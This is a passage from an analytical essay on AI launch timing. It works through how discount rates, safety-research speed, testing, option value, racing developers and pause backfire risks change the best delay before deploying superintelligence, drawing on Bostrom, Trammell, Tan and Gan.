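| 3% | 0.741 | 0.180 | 0.176 |
| 5% | 0.607 | 0.180 | 0.144 |

The late launch is better at a discount rate of 1% a year and slightly worse at 3%. The break-even rate is the logarithm of the ratio of the late launch's undiscounted value to the early launch's, divided by the delay in years. That is ln(0.2376 / 0.180) / 10, or about 2.8% a year. If the same improvement took twenty years, the break-even rate would be 1.4%.

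Without discounting, a ten-year delay is a negligible share of a very long future, so the late launch keeps its score of 0.238. At a discount rate *d*, an endless stream of equally good years is worth only as much as 1/*d* years, which is 100 years at 1% and about 33 at 3%. Ten years are a large part of 33, so at 3% the delay lowers the late launch's score substantially.

The table oversimplifies discounting by keeping F fixed. A planner who discounts at 3% gives half of the weight after a launch to the first 23 years and 95% to the first century. She should therefore estimate F from that century alone, and she can nearly ignore later catastrophes when she estimates S2.

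Discounting reverses much of the earlier conclusion about temporary improvements, which depended on the length of the future. Without discounting, a 20% improvement that lasts for the first century after a launch adds only 0.002% to the value of a million-year future. At a 3% discount rate, it adds 19%, almost as much as a permanent one. An improvement that starts late loses most of its value. If the late world in the main example became 20% better only after its first fifty years, the discounted gain in F would be about 4.5%, and the late launch would score 0.153 instead of 0.176. So if a delay helps mainly by preventing a bad lock-in, that benefit doesn't count for much at a 3% discount rate.

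The table also leaves out the ten years before the late launch. They hardly matter in a million-year future, but at a 3% discount rate they carry 26% of the total weight. If a year of the present world is worth 2% of a year in the best feasible future, the decade of waiting adds about 0.005 to the late launch's score of 0.176, which puts it just ahead of the early launch again. Discounting can favor either date because it shifts weight from the years after the launch to the years before it.

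### Why discounting can delay a launch or hasten it

Bostrom's model for people alive today includes life before the launch, so it shows both effects. As before, a successful launch changes the yearly chance of dying from *m*0 to *m*1 and the quality of a year of life from *q*0 to *q*1. The launch risk, *p*, falls at the rate *r*. Bostrom excludes the chance of dying from his discount rate because *m*0 and *m*1 already cover it.

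A successful launch gives a person *q*1 a year from then on, and death and discounting shrink this stream at the rate *m*1 + *d*. At the moment of launch, success is therefore worth:

*G* = *q*1 / (*m*1 + *d*)

One more year of waiting has three effects. The person gets another year of ordinary life, worth *q*0. Safety work raises the chance of success by *rp*, which is worth *rpG*. But she may die before the launch, and discounting makes the reward less valuable, which together cost her (*m*0 + *d*)(1 − *p*)*G*. The best time to launch is when the gains equal the loss:

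*q*0 + *rpG* = (*m*0 + *d*)(1 − *p*)*G*

If *k* stands for *q*0/*q*1, the quality of life now as a fraction of its quality afterwards, then solving for *p* gives the highest acceptable risk:

acceptable risk = [*m*0 − *k* × *m*1 + (1 − *k*) × *d*] / (*m*0 + *d* + *r*)

When the launch risk falls by 10% a year and life afterwards is twice as good, a perfectly patient person accepts a risk of up to 18.9%. Someone who cares only about the next moment ignores the extra centuries and compares an ordinary moment with a chance of a better one, so she accepts any risk below 1 − *k*, which is 50% here. The formula is a weighted average of these two limits, with weight *m*0 + *r* on the patient limit and *d* on the impatient one. Raising the discount rate therefore always moves the acceptable risk toward 1 − *k*.

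If life after the launch is no better than life now, 1 − *k* is zero. The launch then offers only extra years, most of them far in the future, while the danger is immediate. An impatient person has little reason to accept that risk, so discounting delays the launch. If life afterwards is much better, the improvement begins on the day of the launch, so an impatient person wants to launch sooner.

The direction changes where the two limits are equal. Discounting brings the launch forward if:

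*q*1 / *q*0 > 1 + (*m*0 − *m*1) / *r*

With Bostrom's death rates and a risk that falls by 10% a year, the right-hand side is about 1.23, so life after the launch has to be at least 23% better. The next table gives the best wait, in years, for a starting risk of 50%.

| Life after the launch | No discounting | 1.5% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As good as now | 9.4 | 10.4 | 11.3 | 12.5 |
| 1.23 times as good | 9.3 | 9.3 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
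| Twice as good | 9.2 | 7.7 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Ten times as good | 9.1 | 6.0 | 4.1 | 2.4 |

Bostrom publishes the waits in the whole first row, the three discounted waits in the third row and the 3% wait in the last, and the formula reproduces them all. The remaining figures come from the formula alone. One entry elsewhere in the online version of his paper looks like a mistake. With no discounting and a risk that falls by 1% a year, he gives a wait of 14.3 years for starting risks of both 80% and 95%. His formula gives 14.3 years for 80% but 31.4 years for 95%.

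The first row also shows the effect of counting mortality twice. Suppose surveys find that people discount their own future by 3% a year, of which 2.5 points reflect their chance of dying. Their pure time preference is then 0.5%, and the best wait at equal quality is 9.7 years. An analyst who used the full 3% would recommend 11.3 years. Double counting therefore makes the launch too late here, whereas it made the launch too early in the earlier example for humanity's whole future.

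### When safety work is slow

Discounting doesn't always speed up the launch when life afterwards is twice as good. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, a patient person would accept a risk of about 70%, because waiting for a safer launch would take too long. An impatient person would accept at most 50% if life afterwards is twice as good. Life afterwards has to be about 3.4 times as good for discounting to speed up the launch.

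Bostrom's results for a starting risk of 80% fit this pattern. If life is twice as good after the launch, the best wait is 12.9 years without discounting and 27.1 years with a 3% discount rate. If life is ten times as good, the impatient limit is 90%, and the same discount rate shortens the best wait from 11.7 years to less than three months.

If safety never improves, there is no reason to launch later instead of now, so the choice is between now and never. Discounting then always counts against launching. If life is equally good before and after the launch, a 3% discount rate lowers the cutoff in Bostrom's simplest model from 97% to 44%. This explains an odd pattern in Bostrom's tables for a launch with a constant 50% risk. Without discounting, he recommends launching immediately. At a 3% rate, he recommends never launching, unless life afterwards is twice as good, in which case the cutoff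 is 72% and he again recommends launching immediately.

A medical breakthrough before the launch would make the discount rate matter even more. Suppose doctors reduce everyone's chance of dying to 1 in 1,400 a year without superintelligence. A launch would then add no years to anyone's life, and if it didn't improve the quality of life, people alive today would never have a reason to take the risk. If it made life twice as good, and the risk of catastrophe started at 50% and fell by 10% a year, the best wait would be about 47 years without discounting and 14 years with a 3% discount rate. Bostrom notes that even people who had stopped dying might want to launch without an extremely long delay if they were impatient, life would improve and safety work continued.

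The same condition applies to humanity as a whole if the background hazard replaces individual deaths. If a successful launch would remove a hazard of 0.2% a year, discounting favors an earlier launch as long as the later world is more than about 2% better than the present one. Nearly everyone who expects a good outcome expects a larger improvement than that, so on an impersonal standard a positive discount rate will almost always favor an earlier date.

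### Why the size of the reward stops mattering

At a 3% discount rate, making life after the launch twice as good cuts the best wait from 11.3 years to 6.7. Making it ten times as good cuts the wait to 4.1 years, but making it a thousand times as good cuts it only to 3.6, and improvements beyond that barely shorten it.

As the reward grows, *k* approaches zero, and the acceptable risk approaches a ceiling:

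(*m*0 + *d*) / (*m*0 + *d* + *r*)

This is about 34% at a 3% discount rate, and reaching it from a starting risk of 50% takes 3.6 years. The ceiling exists because the reward cancels out when it is much larger than the value of ordinary life, as it did without discounting. This leaves Binder's rule, with the yearly chance of death plus the discount rate replacing the hazard to humanity.

So an advocate of an immediate launch can't justify a 50% risk just by describing a better future. In this example, she would also have to claim that people are more impatient or dying faster, or that safety work is slower.

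### Letting the reward depend on the date

Bostrom's model holds *q*1 fixed across launch dates, so waiting never leads to a better life afterwards. To include that possibility, let *q*1 change by a fraction *v* for each year of delay, as conditional value did in the earlier rule. Waiting then costs *m*0 + *d* − *v* a year instead of *m*0 + *d*, and the acceptable risk becomes:

[*m*0 + *d* − *v* − *k*(*m*1 + *d*)] / (*m*0 + *d* − *v* + *r*)

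Here *k* compares present life with life after a launch on the chosen date, so *k* also changes as people wait. The table starts from a 3% discount rate, a 50% launch risk that falls by 10% a year, and life that is twice as good after an immediate launch.

| Yearly change in the quality of life after the launch | Best wait |
|---|---|
| −1% | 5.3 years |
| None | 6.7 years |
| +1% | 8.4 years |
| +1.8% | 10.3 years |
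| +3% | 14.0 years |

In the main example, F rose from 25% to 30% over ten years, which is about 1.8% a year. If people alive today shared fully in an improvement at that rate, their best wait would be 10.3 years, longer than the 9.2 years that Bostrom's model gives with no discounting at all. (They might not share in it, if most of the benefit came from institutions that took generations to pay off.)

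These changes still matter even though the effect of quality has a ceiling. Suppose life after an immediate launch would be so good that present life is negligible by comparison. The best wait is then 3.6 years if the reward is the same at every date, and 4.9 years if each year of delay improves it by 1%. That yearly improvement changes the best wait by more than twice as much as raising the reward from ten times the quality of present life to a thousand times.

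## Testing whether the recommended date survives uncertainty

In the main example, the late launch scores 0.238 and the early one 0.180. Every input to these scores is a guess, and the two values of F are the weakest guesses. Before acting on the comparison, the planner should find out which errors in the inputs would change which launch scores higher.

### Finding the break-even

The reversal condition gave the value of late F at which the two dates tie, both with S2 counted and with S1 alone. She can report those two thresholds instead of her own estimates of F.

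Her report to a government could read: "Waiting ten years is better unless it makes the later world more than 9% worse. If waiting doesn't also make later catastrophes less likely, it is worthwhile only if it makes the later world at least 2.3% better." An official who finds an F of 30% absurd can still use those sentences.

The threshold depends on the survival terms, which are uncertain, so she should show how it changes as they vary. The table holds the early launch fixed and gives the change in F at which the dates are equally good.

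| Late S1 | Late S2 of 0.80 | Late S2 of 0.85 | Late S2 of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | +5.9% | −0.3% | −5.9% |
| 0.88 | +2.3% | −3.7% | −9.1% |
| 0.91 | −1.1% | −6.9% | −12.1% |

If these ranges are realistic, she would learn more from studying later survival than from refining her estimate of launch risk. Discounting also changes the threshold. At 1% a year, the later world can no longer be 9% worse and instead has to be about 0.5% better to justify waiting.

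An estimate of quality must also cover the same things as the threshold it is compared with. Mia and Will's figures for Forethought already allow for wars and pandemics, so they should be compared with the 2.3% threshold. A 2035 world that is about 30% or 55% better than a 2027 one far exceeds that threshold, while a 2045 world that is 4% or 25% worse does not meet it.

The threshold applies to the average of F, so a planner can be fairly sure that the later world will be above it and still do better to launch early. Suppose she thinks waiting has an 80% chance of leaving the later world's value unchanged and a 20% chance of halving it. The later world's expected value is then 10% lower, which is just below the threshold.

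She also has to average the values before comparing them. Suppose the early F is equally likely to be 10% or 40%, and that waiting would raise the 10% by half, to 15%, but lower the 40% by 30%, to 28%. Waiting then reduces the average F from 25% to 21.5%, a loss of 14%, so the early launch is better. Averaging the two percentage changes instead gives a 10% improvement and wrongly favors waiting, because it weights both cases equally even though more value is at stake in the 40% case.

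### Which worlds a safer date saves

So far the thresholds treat survival and quality as unrelated. MacAskill and Trammell's example for Forethought links them. Well-run worlds have a 2% risk and a value of 19%, badly run worlds have a 38% risk and a value of 1%, and the two kinds are equally likely. These numbers give three different averages.

| Average value | Worlds it covers | What it is for |
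|---|---|---|
| 10% | All worlds, as if every one survived | Scoring a launch that carries no risk |
| 12% | Worlds that survive | Scoring a risky launch, by multiplying it by the chance of survival |
| 1.9% | Worlds that would have been destroyed | Valuing a reduction in risk |

The 12% figure is higher than 10% because catastrophe removes more of the bad worlds than the good ones. The overall probability of survival is 80%, and 0.80 × 12% gives the correct expected value of 9.6%. A planner who multiplied 0.80 by the plain average of 10% would get 8%, which is too low.

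MacAskill and Trammell conclude that preventing catastrophe is about a fifth as valuable here as it first appears, comparing 1.9% with 10%. But their model defines F as the value given survival, so someone who applied it ignoring correlation would start from 12% and overestimate the value by a factor of more than six.

The same correlation lowers the break-even loss of quality, which is the most a delay can worsen the surviving worlds and still be worthwhile. Suppose a late launch halves the risk in both kinds of world, to 1% and 19%, so that survival rises from 80% to 90%. A planner who kept F at 12% would accept a delay that made every surviving world up to 11% worse. But most of the additional surviving worlds are badly run, so the average F falls to 10.9%. The expected value then rises by only 2%, and the break-even loss is 1.9%.

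The idea comes from *Which World Gets Saved* (Trammell, 2018). An asteroid is as likely to hit a good world as a bad one, so deflecting it saves an average world. But nuclear war is more likely in a world where people remain violent, so preventing it disproportionately saves violent worlds. If violent worlds had futures worse than no future at all, the risk of war would act as a "fuse" that cut off the worst futures.

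Commenters replied that many catastrophes are accidents, and that one leader starting a war is weak evidence of how people in general will behave centuries later. Trammell accepted the point about accidents, which also matters for launches. If a system would have been misaligned because the technical problem is hard, its failure is weak evidence about the society that built it. But if it would have been misaligned because companies skipped tests they knew they needed, the same companies may be running the world that survives because of a delay. A planner can often tell whether the correlation between the risk of catastrophe and the quality of the world afterwards is positive or negative, but she will rarely know its size, so she should calculate the break-even with a weak correlation and again with a strong one.

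### Replacing the date with a policy

A date chosen today may turn out to be wrong as people learn more. Bostrom therefore builds two more models, in which the pace of safety work changes and the planner can respond to evidence.

In the phased model, researchers can't study the most dangerous system until it exists. Before then, safety work lowers the risk by 5% or 10% a year. Once AGI is ready to deploy, they can study it directly and use it to help with the research. Risk then falls by 70% a year for 0.3 years, 25% a year for another year, 5% or 10% a year for five more, and 2% a year after that. Bostrom keeps his person-affecting standard and assumes a 3% discount rate, life twice as good after the launch, and mildly diminishing returns to extra years.

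The next table covers the case in which AGI is available immediately and the five-year stage has the slower rate. The pauses are Bostrom's, and the last column is calculated from his rates.

| Risk when AGI first becomes available | Best pause | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 1% |
| 5% | 3.6 months | 3.5% |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 10% |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 26% |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 32% |
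| 99% | 6.3 years | 40% |

The same few pause lengths recur because waiting is worthwhile only while risk is falling quickly, and the pace drops at the end of each stage. The recommended pause therefore changes fairly little with the initial risk, and a planner who can't tell a 20% risk from a 50% one would pause for 1.3 years either way. But it also depends on when progress slows, and Bostrom chose the stage lengths for illustration.

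The best length for the pause also depends on how likely people are to die during it. If near-AGI systems doubled everyone's chance of dying, for instance by spreading biological weapons, the best pause at an 80% risk would fall from 6.3 years to 2.6. If new medicine instead cut mortality to the level expected after a successful launch, the best pause would rise to 18 years.

Bostrom also lets the planner shorten the period before AGI. Suppose that period would normally last five years, with risk starting at 50% and falling by 5% a year. The best plan is then to reach AGI at once and pause for 1.3 years. That pause removes almost half the risk, while the five earlier years would remove less than a quarter.

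This advice to hurry assumes that life after the launch is equally good whenever the launch happens. Under Bostrom's settings, launching after 6.3 years is as good as launching after 1.3 years if the five extra years make life after the launch about 5.5% better. That is an improvement of little more than 1% a year, so someone who expects society to use the time even moderately well should not hurry through the first stage.

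### Letting tests decide

The testing model drops the phased model's assumption that the planner knows the risk at every moment. When AGI becomes available, its risk could be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and she considers all seven equally likely. Safety work follows the same stages as in the phased model. Each time it has cut the risk by another fifth, she runs a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk.

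By the first test, the average risk has dropped from 50% to 40%. Under Bayes' rule, a pass lowers her estimate to 24%, because the safer types were more likely to pass, and a failure raises it to 64%. One result changes her estimate a lot but still leaves a lot of doubt, since a system with a 40% risk passes more often than it fails. Tests also become rare as progress slows. In the version tabulated above, she gets two in the first eight months, a third after about 20 months and a fourth after six years.

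Bostrom computes the best rule for launching or waiting after each possible sequence of results. In that version, a system that starts with a 1% risk launches after 1.4 years on average, and one that starts with a 99% risk launches after 8.9 years. The system with the 1% risk launches later than it would if the decision-maker knew it was safe.

A planner without tests has to choose one pause for all seven types. A planner with tests launches about 14 months later on average, and the average risk at launch falls from 22.9% to 20.6%. Tests have the opposite effect when the five-year stage has the faster rate of progress. A planner without tests then waits 6.3 years because some systems might be dangerous. Tests let her release systems sooner if they pass, so the average wait falls to 4.2 years and the average risk rises from 15.4% to 16.9%.

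Bostrom counts both changes as improvements because people alive today gain from earlier launches. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's whole future could instead keep the longer wait and use the information from the same tests to lower the risk.

Testing raises expected utility by no more than 3.6% in any of the eight versions, partly because the tests are infrequent and crude. Bostrom adds that testing helps only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

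### The value of keeping the choice open

A planner who waits can still launch next year, but she can't undo a launch. If she expects to learn something useful by then, being able to choose later has value in itself. Economists call this *option value*.

The evidence can be about the quality of the later world as well as the system's safety. In the main example, suppose the late F is equally likely to be 30%, if public institutions are improving, or 20%, if they are decaying, and that two years of observation would show which. Launching now is worth 0.180, launching after two years is worth 0.175, and committing to a ten-year wait is worth 0.198 on average. If the institutions are improving, she waits the full ten years and gets 0.238. If they are decaying, she launches after two years and gets 0.175. The average is 0.206, 4% better than the best fixed date, and all of the gain comes from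 the decaying case, where the evidence changes her plan.

A rival can destroy most of this value. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) starts from the standard result that uncertainty favors delaying an irreversible investment, and shows how a winner-takes-all race undermines it. Suppose that a launch by either of two developers has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs each of them *D*. Success is worth 100 to whoever launches first and nothing to the other. Launching first is then worth 80 − 0.2*D*, and letting the rival go first is worth −0.2*D*. Launching first is better by 80 however large *D* is, so a worse catastrophe gives neither developer a stronger reason to wait.

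*D* cancels out only if the rival would launch anyway, at the same risk. If one developer's restraint would persuade the other to wait, then waiting prevents some catastrophes and *D* matters again. Tan contrasts this result with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the period before a race begins, in which mutual restraint is stable when the expected harm exceeds the advantage of going first. Option value calculated for humanity as a whole is a poor guide to what a single company will do, so a planner who recommends waiting has to explain what would keep the others waiting too. Tan proposes making developers liable for unsafe launches and sharing the winner's prize.

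### What the pause itself leaves behind

A delay has to be enforced, and the method of enforcement can change the later world more than the extra years do. Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire, and many of them correspond to a term in the formula.

| What goes wrong | What it mainly damages |
|---|---|
| Work moves to less careful developers or secret programs | S1 |
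| Chips and algorithms keep improving, and progress is explosive when the pause ends | S1 |
| Rules produce paperwork that crowds out real safety work | S1 |
| An exemption for national security moves AI into the military | S2 and F |
| Countries accuse each other of cheating, and a conflict follows | S2 and F |
| Recession makes people see the world as a fight over limited resources | F |
| The controls that enforce the pause become permanent | F |
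| A brief moratorium hardens into a permanent ban | The chance of launching at all |

Other failures damage later decisions. If a pause comes too early and seems pointless, people may refuse another when it would help. If campaigners warn of disaster and none happens, they may lose the influence they need later.

The break-even turns such worries into testable claims. In the main example with F at 25% for both dates, suppose a pause might leave behind a control apparatus that halves the value of the later world. Waiting is still better if the chance of this is below about 18%. If the danger is instead a permanent ban, and a world that never launches counts for nothing, the limit is about 9%. If a well-used delay would otherwise raise F to 30%, the limits rise to about 48% and 24%. Critics and supporters of a pause can debate these probabilities without first agreeing on what an ideal future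 looks like.

The probabilities also depend on who imposes the pause. Bostrom prefers that the leading developer use its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new agency and ends when a competitor catches up, but it would be short because the leading developers are only a few months apart. A government moratorium can last longer, but it is more likely to lead to militarization and to outlast its purpose, especially if it comes from a political movement that stigmatizes the technology. An international ban with good inspections could avoid exempting military programs, but if it became permanent, development could not continue anywhere.

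A limited agreement may keep more of the benefits. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors confirm that their biggest data centers are idle. If this worked, the two governments would enter the transition with a tested method of checking on each other, which could raise S2 and F as well as S1. Even a failed campaign for a pause might bring more money for safety research and more serious preparation. Bostrom thinks a pause could plausibly backfire in many ways, but he doesn't estimate how likely any of them is, so his list doesn't by itself show that the average effect is bad.

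### Reporting risk and value separately

If a planner still distrusts any single score that multiplies a probability of survival by a guess about quality after these checks, she can report the two side by side. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) does this for proposals to slow down frontier AI.

The model follows one AI developer from the point at which AI automates software engineering to the point at which it outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. The developer divides its computing power among paying customers, research on stronger models, and safety research. At any moment, the hazard of catastrophe is:

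(state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−*z*)

State hazard is the risk of operating the current model (a state risk), and step hazard is the risk of moving to a stronger one (a transition risk). Safety research builds up knowledge, *z*, which reduces both.

A regulator promises to keep the monthly hazard below about 0.049. It also promises that no stage of development will arrive more than 12 months late, so that a foreign rival can't overtake. Whether it can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows. Gan measures productivity relative to a value fitted to judgments from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the fitted scenario, development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe.

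Without safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling. Researchers would have to halve it nearly six times to reach the ceiling, which takes at least 17.2 months at the fitted productivity, even if they use all the computing power. The promises allow 30 months, so no policy can keep both if research productivity is less than 0.57 times the fitted value.

Gan also constructs a policy that works at 0.69 or above. For a year, the developer puts everything into safety research. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it can repeat the full-speed development path with an eighth of that power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. Between 0.57 and 0.69, the answer is unknown. A regulator can use these two thresholds, like the break-even for F, to identify what it still needs to find out.

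At the fitted productivity, the risk of catastrophe is 2% under this policy and 75% at full speed. At a productivity of 0.69, the policy's risk is 8%. The policy gives up 13% of the value of five years of AI services, and customers get no services in the first two years.

Gan's results also complicate the advice to save a pause for the end. In the basic scenario, a 12-month pause for safety research does the most good at the start, when it cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. A pause that starts after about month 17 raises the risk, because the developer is already operating a dangerous model and new knowledge can prevent little further danger. Bostrom's phased model doesn't include this danger from the existing system during a pause. In Gan's comparison, a later pause becomes clearly better only if stronger models triple the productivity of safety research and half of what researchers learn early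 stops being useful. The best time to start is then month 9, which gives a risk of 27% instead of 30%.

Reporting risk and loss of services separately avoids having to say how many months of AI services a percentage point of extinction risk is worth. People who disagree about that can still accept both columns. But someone still has to choose between policies when neither is better on both counts. At the fitted productivity, for example, a regulator could choose a policy with a 2% risk and a 13% loss of services, or one with an 8% risk and a 4.1% loss.

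If a catastrophe would wipe out the five years of services and everything after them, the safer policy is better as long as the future beyond those five years is worth more than about half as much as the services. Nearly everyone would accept that it is, but that is a value judgment that the two columns don't include.

Service value is also a narrow measure. It covers only a few years and depends on how much computing power customers get and how good the models are. Gan doesn't weight it by the chance of survival. It leaves out who controls the most powerful systems, whether people can still correct their mistakes, and what they want to use the technology for. Two policies with the same risk and the same loss of services could therefore lead to futures of very different quality.
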